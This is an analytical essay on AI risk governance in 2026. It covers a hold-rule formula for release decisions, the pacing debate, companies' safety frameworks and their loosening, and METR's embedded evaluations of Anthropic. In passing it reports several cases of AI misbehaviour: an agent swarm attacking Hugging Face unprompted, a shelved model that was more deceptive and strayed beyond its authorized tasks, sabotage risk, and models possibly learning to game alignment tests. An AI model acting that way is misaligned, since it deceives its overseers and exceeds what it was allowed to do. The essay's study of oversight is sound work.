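Under the hold rule, a developer should hold a model back when the probability of catastrophe exceeds the benefit divided by the loss (p > B / L). If one party puts the loss at 100 times the benefit and another puts it at 1,000 times, their limits are 1% and 0.1%. If both accept a probability of 0.4%, the first would release the model and the second would hold it back, although they agree on the facts. New evidence would end the dispute only if it moved the probability above 1%, where both would hold back, or below 0.1%, where both would release.

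Whether evidence can move the estimate that far depends on where the 0.4% comes from. It could be an average over a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, with p at 2%, and an 80% chance that it is fairly safe, with p at 0.01%. A perfect test would then end the dispute whatever the result, without changing anyone's aims. But if the test never raises a false alarm and misses 40% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 0.19%, so the cautious party still holds back. A clean result would satisfy both parties only if the test missed fewer than about 19% of dangerous models.

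The 0.4% could also be a well-established figure, like the failure rate of a familiar machine. In that case, further testing won't resolve the disagreement, and the parties have to bargain or let someone with authority over both choose the limit.

Disagreement over means enters through the rule's assumption that holding back prevents the whole loss. If a rival would release a similar model anyway, holding back prevents only a share of the loss, e. The developer should then hold back only when

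p > B / (e × L).

If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit and e is 20%, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The table shows what each party would do at four agreed probabilities.

| Agreed probability | Loss 100 times the benefit | Loss 1,000 times the benefit | Loss 1,000 times, but holding back prevents only 20% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 0.4% | Go ahead | Hold back | Go ahead |
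| 0.7% | Go ahead | Hold back | Hold back |
| 2% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

At 0.4%, the parties in the last two columns disagree even though they fear the same catastrophe equally. Evidence could settle their dispute, but only evidence about what rivals will do.

### The dispute over slowing AI in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, the head of Anthropic called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions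 of dollars of damage.

Amodei thinks a pause made "little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two for that work could greatly reduce the risk. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He also argues that delay would harm people, because he expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, pacing lowers the probability of catastrophe and keeps most of the benefit, while a pause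 gives up much of the benefit and may prevent little of the harm.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants to pause first and negotiate afterwards. Writing for the group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown by the United States alone would end too soon. The group would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's government was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. On this view, the pause is partly a bargaining move, and the fear that China would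 overtake a paused United States is an objection only if the pause continues after talks fail.

Amodei and Lifland both fear losing control of AI, and neither is willing to let China develop powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about a factual question: how close researchers are to solving the control problem. An extra year or two is very valuable if a solution is close and nearly useless if it is many years away. They also differ over means. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, while Lifland prefers to cap the computation that companies use for AI research. With a cap, regulators would not have to judge whether each model is safe enough, which Lifland expects to remain contentious because the science of risk assessment is immature.

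Both like the idea of a waiting period, during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's modeling suggests that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day version, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if developers kept it up throughout. All these estimates are medians of very wide distributions. Two months would be a useful part of the extra year Amodei wants, but would hardly matter if the work will take many years.

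#### Opponents of robust regulation

In September, President Trump made a claim about facts when he called an AI takeover "a HOAX", and one about means when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Two other remarks mainly concern aims. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he said the United States must not lose an AI race with China, and Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quotes him telling the United Nations that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the opposite view on aims, saying in a statement that ABC News quotes that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

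A person can accept that there is some danger and still oppose new rules because they think regulation would certainly delay large benefits, help China, and add little to existing law. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, takes roughly this position on means. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports him as saying that companies are free to slow down voluntarily, and that product liability should discipline them instead of a system of government approval. Liability leaves the decision with the company, which knows its model best, but makes the company pay for harm. This brings the company's own loss, L in the hold rule, closer to the public's.

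Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability alone isn't enough.

By November Trump was telling Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports of what he said next differ. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the phrase as "any form of globalist regulation". The difference matters because only the second version would leave room for strong domestic rules. Both versions fit his earlier statements. He had rejected a "globalist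 scheme" at the United Nations, and he had also dismissed calls for domestic guardrails by claiming that the industry is already regulated, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

#### Large companies and open models

Other critics want limits but don't trust the people proposing them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unregulated race for market share is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He asks who should set the pace, and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, at a time when Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That reassures the leading companies, but a critic could take it as an admission that pacing would protect their position. Trump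 assumed the opposite when he asked what industry leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Whether thresholds would protect the leaders or ruin them depends largely on how much compliance costs and whether small developers are exempt.

Defenders of open models, whose weights anyone can download, worry that some thresholds would amount to a ban on publishing any model above them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use the model or take it back, so it couldn't meet a threshold that requires such safeguards. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what closed models might never have provided. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market, under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. A public consortium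 in Switzerland trained a national model and released its weights, data and code. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) starts from the question of who should control what may become the most powerful tool humanity has ever built. People who consider concentrated control a harm will count it against a strict threshold, even if it causes no deaths.

People can agree on how far open models lag behind closed ones and still want opposite rules. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Defenders of open models can say that a threshold for closed models gains only a few months, so it isn't worth much. Their opponents can say that open models will soon have the same dangerous abilities, so a threshold has to cover them too.

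The table sorts the main questions in the 2026 dispute by kind.

| Question | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Would an extra year or two be enough to make advanced AI safe? | Facts | Results from safety research, though they may come too late |
| How much risk is worth taking to stay ahead of China? | Aims | A political decision |
| Would China accept a joint slowdown? | Means | An attempt to negotiate one |
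| Do compute caps work better than capability thresholds? | Means | Modeling at first, then trials of each |
| Is liability enough to make companies careful? | Means | Court cases, but only after harm |
| Should the most capable models be open to everyone? | Mostly aims | A political decision, informed by tests of what the models enable |

### Agreeing on a line without agreeing on the reasons

People who disagree about aims and means can still support the same rule. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the parties settle what to do and leave the reasons open. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy, where scholars worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, seemed divided from those worried about much more powerful future systems. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared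 practical problem is urgent. One of their precedents is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In another, scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete policy goals and helped bring about the arms control treaty of 1972.

Stix and Maas sort disagreements into epistemic, normative and pragmatic ones, which correspond closely to facts, aims and means. But their epistemic category includes the probability that someone requires before acting. Under the hold rule, that probability is B / L, which depends on how much a person values the benefit and fears the loss. Treating it as a scientific question suggests that more research would produce agreement, when it might not.

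The clearest agreement of this sort in 2026 was over embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei wants them because nobody can verify a promise to slow down without them. Lifland supports them too, although he would much rather pause. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, puts low odds on an AI catastrophe and is wary of new regulation, but he also favors giving independent evaluators meaningful access. He doesn't think companies should grade their own work, and he expects independent assessments to help customers compare models and insurers judge risk. Amodei says a White House accord recommended similar steps, even though Trump prefers self-regulation to government rules (The New Indian Express, *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, 2026).

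This range of support is impressive, but embedded evaluators, like other ways of gathering evidence, require fairly little sacrifice. An agreement to withhold models would be harder to reach and easier to break.

Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle, because the parties never work out the conditions under which they would disagree. Suppose one party would accept a 1% probability of catastrophe and estimates it at 2%, while another would accept 0.1% and estimates it at 0.5%. Both want to hold the model back, so they sign a joint statement. Then a new safeguard cuts both estimates to a third. The first party's estimate falls to 0.67%, below its limit, so it wants to release the model. The second party's falls to 0.17%, still above its limit, so it wants to keep holding back. The agreement fails even though both parties think the risk has fallen, and each may suspect the other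 of never having meant it.

They also describe these agreements as stopgaps. Settling quickly on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led everyone to prefer another. A law with a 60-day waiting period, for example, might satisfy legislators before they had seriously considered compute caps.

### Wording that postpones the dispute

The third danger Stix and Maas describe is agreement on words alone. Unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests, a principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" does not commit its supporters to anything, and it can hide the disagreement that people need to discuss.

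Amodei's proposals for legislation include a government power to block models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined administrative process. The party with a 1% limit and the party with a 0.1% limit could both agree to this, because each would take "unacceptable" to mean above its own limit. They would then disagree about whether to block a model with a 0.4% risk. By that point the developer would have a finished model and impatient investors, and its rivals might be weeks behind. Lifland expects disputes like this but supports the power anyway, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks in the public interest. His position is reasonable, because the law would at least settle who decides, even if the standard is vague.

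The proposed bans on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, have the same problem. Lorica asks whether a ban would cover a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software, or one that lets an agent run experiments and pick the best results. Without an enforceable definition, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. Two legislators could vote for the same ban with different activities in mind.

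Amodei acknowledges that self-improvement is a broad spectrum and offers the waiting period as a way to draw a line. A number of days leaves little to interpret, but the period would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make a series of small improvements and argue that none was significant. Lifland's estimate of a two-month delay generously assumes that the period applies to every improvement. If it applied only to large ones, people who had agreed to a two-month delay might get a much shorter one.

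Fewer people will sign a statement when its wording is exact, but the refusals are informative. Someone who will sign "unacceptable risk" but not "0.1%" would probably accept a risk above 0.1%. Negotiators who can't agree on a figure can still agree on who will decide, by what date, and what happens to the model in the meantime. The last of these is the hardest to agree on, because it gives one side a reason to prolong the dispute. The cautious side gains from delay if the company must hold the model back until the dispute ends, and the other side gains if the company may release it at once.

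### Arguing about evidence instead of aims

People who disagree about aims have a reason to argue about evidence instead, because "the evidence is too weak" sounds more neutral than "I would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for this product." In the two-party example, the first party could dismiss the 0.4% estimate as speculation and the second could call it far too low, even though neither would change its position if the estimate were exactly right.

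A simple check is to grant the other side's facts and ask whether the conclusion changes. Trump argues against limits on the grounds that the danger is a hoax and that China would pull ahead. If the second reason is enough for him, proof of the danger would not change his policy. The same check works on people who want limits. Someone who opposes open models because they could help with weapons can say whether they would accept open release if careful trials found no uplift.

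Before a test, each side can also write down its estimate of the probability and the limit above which it would hold back. If only the estimates differ, the dispute is about facts and the test is worth running. If the limits differ, both sides know before they pay for the test that it may not end the argument.

The parties can also say which result would change their position. In the earlier example, the cautious party could promise to accept release after a clean result from a test that catches at least 81% of dangerous models. A party that can't name any such result is arguing about something other than the test. A party can evade the question by demanding impossible proof, such as proof that the probability is below one in a million, but this amounts to a decision to hold the model back, and the other side can treat it as one.

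Few of the people in the 2026 dispute have made statements this definite. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he doesn't say what finding would convince it. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Naming a finding would give such critics something to check. Lifland does say when the United States should resume after a pause, but his conditions are also open to dispute, since someone eager to resume could declare after a month that the talks with China had failed, while someone who wanted to prolong the pause could keep them going for years.

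When parties disagree over means, they can each predict a measure's effect and then try it for a fixed period. A trial of a waiting period won't be conclusive, because nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without it. But with an expiry date, the parties would still have to compare their predictions with the results before they could renew the rule.

A government can also have outside experts estimate the probability and elected officials set the limit. If the experts publish an estimate of 0.4%, an official who allows the release has to defend accepting that risk.

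## How companies apply their own thresholds

Inside an AI company, the people who judge the evidence about a model usually also decide how much risk to accept. They follow a document that the company wrote and can change, and they often apply it when the model is nearly ready to sell.

### From a test result to a decision

At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which explains how dangerous the company's models are and why it considers the danger acceptable. Other employees look for gaps in the argument. The draft and their comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic then informs its board and the trust that helps govern the company. They have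 to approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

At OpenAI, staff write one report on test results and another on planned safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group reviews both and advises the company's leadership, which can also decide without the group. A board committee can reverse leadership's decision. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" but doesn't name them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes both companies' arrangements as of 2025.

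| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Unnamed governance bodies |
| Role of the board | Learns of the decision afterwards, with one exception | A committee can reverse the decision | No risk committee named |
| What the public sees | A Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions | The factors behind major releases | No commitment to publish test results |

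Of the three, OpenAI's board has the clearest written power to stop a release, and Anthropic promises to publish the most.

The companies also differ in when their duties begin. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. Anthropic must report on some models that only its own staff use. If it determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers an unreleased system called Model 2, also describes a review before internal deployment. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, so a model can be in use inside the company for weeks before outsiders learn of the risk.

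Companies are often vague about the safeguards they will apply when a model crosses one of their higher thresholds. OpenAI's framework described security for High models in detail but not for Critical ones, and Google DeepMind's introduced its list of protections against misuse with the words "may include". If a model could replace the specialists needed to make a novel weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go further and secure models even against well-resourced attackers. Anthropic has therefore not committed to doing everything it believes the danger calls for when a model crosses this threshold.

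### Four decisions

In May 2025, a written threshold clearly led Anthropic to activate stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required them because the company could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold for helping novices make weapons. Anthropic later reported that it had added the protections at reasonable cost, so the case doesn't show whether the company would have followed a very expensive rule.

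The online commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its filtering of contractors' traffic.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos although no capability threshold in its policy required it to. By March 2026 the company had found that the model could hack at the level of a nation-state, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). In April it announced Project Glasswing to head off a cybersecurity crisis, and it kept access to Mythos-class models restricted until June. Version 2.2 of the policy had only listed cyberattacks as an ability to investigate, and said the company would consider tiered access for models that were good at them. The 2026 rewrite has no cyber threshold. Because no threshold imposed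 the restriction, the policy also set no test that Anthropic had to pass before lifting it.

OpenAI applied a different kind of safety standard when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that the company had dropped the planned October release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. A capability threshold might not have caught this, because a model can behave worse than its predecessor without being more capable.

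In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates as Critical for cyberattacks. Its framework required adequate safeguards for a Critical model and committed the company to halt development without them. The framework did not specify those safeguards in detail, so OpenAI's leaders had to judge whether the ones they had were enough. The UK AI Security Institute's December test could not inform that judgment because the institute ran it with the safeguards off.

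In both cases where a company withheld a model from the public, it went beyond what its capability thresholds required. This is mildly reassuring about how the companies behaved in 2026, but it is weaker evidence that thresholds work, since they are meant to restrain companies when executives would prefer to go ahead.

### How a company loosens its own limits

A company can redefine a threshold so that fewer models cross it, keep the threshold but require less when a model crosses it, or replace a fixed rule with a duty to make a reasoned case, which gives the company more room to decide later. Anthropic has done all three since 2023, while also adding new duties. The table draws on the change logs Anthropic publishes with its policy.

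| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Ability to copy itself no longer triggers safeguards; a general case replaces tests fixed in advance; up to six months between full assessments, not three | New threshold for AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programs |
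| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Strongest safeguards become recommendations to the industry | Regular Risk Reports; public safety goals |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | None stated | None stated; clarifies the research threshold and the freedom to pause |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | None | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
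| 3.3 (May 2026) | Novel-weapons threshold requires replacing experts, not just helping | None |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular staff; narrower research threshold | Company must disclose that it has made redactions |

Anthropic made its firmest commitment in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The wording was softer by version 2.2, which said Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the safeguards were ready.

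Some of the changes in 2024 followed lapses. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. One set of tests was also not designed to leave the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. The company began tracking the gaps in elicitation, but it responded to the other two lapses by doubling the interval between tests and removing the sixfold figure. It said that the three-month schedule had led to rushed testing, and that nobody could yet calculate the right margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but a company that changes a rule after breaking it should expect outsiders to ask whether it would have changed the rule if compliance had been easy.

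Anthropic changed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it activated the standard for Opus 4. The standard already excluded insiders working for the most sophisticated states from the threats it covered, and the change excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting unfiltered answers, and that a widely shared trick for defeating the filters was more likely to cause this than theft of the model. This argument is reasonable for novices, but the company still narrowed the requirement just as it took effect.

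Besides citing ambiguous test results and slow governments, Anthropic said it rewrote its policy in 2026 because one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that found the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic said it could have defined the policy's higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

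Holden Karnofsky, who made the case for if-then commitments in a 2024 paper, had joined Anthropic by then and defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

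If a company can withdraw a promise when its competitors do less, the promise gives the public little protection during a race, when the public most needs it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes a related criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose 2025 frameworks let them consider competitors' practices when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate.

The argument from ambiguity is harder to assess. In 2024 Anthropic dropped tests fixed in advance, so it caused some of the later uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold. But keeping those tests would not have removed much of that uncertainty, because the company's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, and a pass no longer shows that a model is dangerous.

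### Scoring the frameworks

The same study, by the nonprofit SaferAI, appeared in December 2025 and scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Four areas counted equally toward the total: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results.

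Anthropic scored highest at 34%, then OpenAI at 33%, the Abu Dhabi company G42 at 24% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of the gap without new scientific advances.

| Weak item | Scores |
|---|---|
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% for all twelve |
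| Process for discovering new kinds of risk | 10% or less for all twelve |
| Tolerated risk stated as severity and probability | 10% or less for all twelve |
| Numerical standard for safeguards against misuse | 10% or less for all twelve |
| Senior executive responsible for risk | 0% for eight |
| Internal audit of risk management | 0% for seven |

The missing numerical standard could be, for example, that attempts to get around the safeguards must succeed less than 1% of the time. Without such a figure, a company can test its safeguards thoroughly and still decide afterwards what result is good enough.

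The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with careful practices but a thin document scores poorly. A company can also earn points for promises it doesn't keep. According to the study, xAI promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which placed third. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework. The 2026 rewrite would probably lose points for weaker promises and gain some for its Risk Reports.

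### Checks from outside

Employees are often the first to be able to notice that a company has broken its own rules. Under its current policy, Anthropic lets staff report possible violations anonymously and choose who receives the report. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. But the public may never hear of a confirmed violation, because under the policy Anthropic "may" announce one but does not have to.

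Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures. The review does not assess whether the company's decisions were sound.

External reviewers have begun to examine the decisions themselves. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice run that examined whether the company's models might sabotage its work. Anthropic published it in October 2025 alongside an internal review and one by METR. Under Anthropic's current policy, external reviewers receive a nearly unredacted Risk Report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They must also say whether the redactions were justified.

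In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, a rating Anthropic had raised from "very low" in its August report. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments led to only minor changes.

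Their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

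This is a much weaker endorsement than the word "agree" implies. An argument that rests on what models can't do gets weaker as models become more capable, while one based on good safeguards might last longer. The review also shows why access matters, because examples withheld from the public changed the reviewers' view of the monitoring.

Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced much wider access for METR. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR staff now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators may not hold shares in the company they assess. These terms partly supply the promise of non-interference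 that no framework contained in 2025.

Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It used that right heavily in November, when METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers advance faster. Anthropic let METR disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them, but readers have to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence showed.

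*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published a month before the evaluators began working inside Anthropic, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. The October and November reviews suggest that these ties have not prevented public criticism. Gyges's objection about METR's authority is more serious. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

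Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors normally check a company's claims against an accepted method, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Legal authority would not solve this problem. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. She worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" safety before the science can support it, and wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that researchers can work out good standards. Anthropic's redactions in November removed this kind of evidence.

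## The automated research threshold at Anthropic

Most of the evidence that Anthropic redacted in November concerned its threshold for AI systems that automate research. On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

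Unlike helping someone make a weapon, speeding up AI research is dangerous mainly because it brings other dangers sooner. Anthropic set the threshold because faster AI research could by itself make every other threat in its policy develop very quickly. It would also leave less time for tests and safeguards. An earlier section showed that a developer that tests every six months, while abilities double every 3.6 months, needs an early-warning line at 31% of the real threshold. If progress ran twice as fast, six months would bring as much growth as a year does now, and the line would have to drop to 10%.

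The threshold formally covers research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, because its models are probably strongest in that field and progress there is easier to measure.

### Two ways to cross it

Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met if either of two conditions holds. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.

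The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

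Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use 3 times as much training computation each year and get 3 times as much out of each operation, so the effective scale-up is 9-fold. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81-fold. In general, if the baseline is a b-fold scale-up a year and progress runs r times as fast, the yearly scale-up is

bʳ.

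Anthropic warns that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. If computation still grows 3-fold in the faster year, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Even tripling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough, because they also need chips to test their ideas.

Earlier versions of the policy put the baseline at about 35-fold a year, so doubling the rate meant roughly 1,000-fold a year. Against that baseline, an 81-fold year is 1.24 times the baseline rate. The 9-fold figure is only an illustration, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic lowered the threshold. But the current policy gives no actual figure for the baseline, so the company has to choose one when it applies the test.

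Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, leaving progress at its old pace. In that case, there would be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue rather than speed up. This fits the threshold's purpose, though progress could jump once the shortage ended. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

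### The risk reports of February and August

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, based partly on a survey of staff about using Claude Opus 4.6. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially well before it replaced the researchers, a possibility Anthropic's argument did not account for. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations and the lack of any public report of automation suggested that the model could not do the researchers' work.

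*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration in progress at "less than a factor of 2" in the public version of its August Risk Report. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025, but it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining that pace.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

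METR read both versions and calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. In the 9-fold example, that means a 76-fold scale-up in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2, a difference far too small to measure. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but a reader would probably have imagined a number well below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

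METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 15 models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

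The estimate is so close to the threshold that the outcome depends on the burden of proof. In 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Under the same rule, a plausible crossing in July would have been enough to treat the research threshold as met. Under version 3.4, however, the research threshold is met only if Anthropic "determines" that it is, so the company could keep assessing the data.

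### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its second report of November 5, METR compared Anthropic's pace of progress in the year to October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

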